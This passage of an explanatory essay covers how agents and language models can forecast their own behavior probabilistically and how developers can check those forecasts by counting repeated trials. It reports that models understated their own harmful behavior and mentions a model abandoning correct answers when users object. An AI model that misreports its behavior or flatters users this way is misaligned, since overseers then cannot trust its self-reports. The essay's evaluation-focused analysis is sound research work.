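An unpredictable agent can avoid these problems by reporting a probability, such as "I will go left with 70 percent probability." One choice is weak evidence of whether the report was right, since both outcomes are compatible with it. But suppose the agent makes the same forecast 100 times. If the forecast is right and the draws are independent, the agent will go left between 61 and 79 times in about 95 percent of such series. If the real probability were 50 percent, the agent would go left 61 or more times in fewer than one in fifty series.

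Under the scoring rule introduced earlier, an agent gets its best average score by reporting its true odds. If it goes left 70 percent of the time, its average penalty is 0.88 bits if it reports 70 percent and 1.35 bits if it reports 95 percent to seem more dependable.

Stating odds in advance also makes it harder for an agent to blame every failed forecast on bad luck. If it repeatedly gives an action a 1 percent chance and then takes it 20 percent of the time, it has given inaccurate odds, however it explains each case. For a single draw, a cryptographic commitment lets the agent prove afterward that it followed the result.

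An agent that reports bad predictions of its own moves may be lying, but an honest agent with a poor self-model can produce exactly the same record. To show that the agent lied, we would need evidence that it had a better estimate than the one it reported.

### Asking language models how they will behave

Suppose a developer asks a language model whether it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. If the model does this in 10 percent of such conversations, neither "yes" nor "no" gives the developer that rate, and "no" will be false in some conversations even if the model understands itself perfectly. The developer would learn more by asking in how many of 100 such conversations the model would give in, then running them and counting how often it does.

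Rare behavior takes many more trials to detect than common behavior. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 300 conversations has a 74 percent chance of finding no examples. If it does so once in 100, the chance falls to 5 percent. So finding no examples in 300 conversations is good evidence against the higher rate but only weak evidence against the lower one.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, models' forecasts understated their own harmful behavior by an average of 42 percentage points on one test. Sampling noise can't explain an error this large and one-sided, but the forecasts aren't necessarily lies, because the models might have no better estimate to give.

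One of the study's checks was a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Survey researchers use this method when they suspect that people are hiding embarrassing answers, because nobody has to admit to anything in particular. Where direct questions had failed to reveal hidden knowledge in the models, the list experiment revealed none either. This is some evidence that the models weren't withholding a more accurate forecast, although a model might answer the list question in the same flattering way as a direct one.

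If the models have no real estimate, their answers may be closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which Marsili describes as assertions whose truth the speaker hasn't assessed. Applying either word to a language model assumes that it has something like beliefs, which is disputed. A developer can measure the forecasts' accuracy without settling that question.

The developer can do this only for behavior that takes few resources to test. *Strangers to Themselves* points out that tests take the most resources for long tasks that involve tools or several parties, where a model's own account would be most useful. A good record on short conversations would be some reason to trust the model's forecasts about longer tasks, but the model may behave differently there, and its self-model may not have learned the difference.
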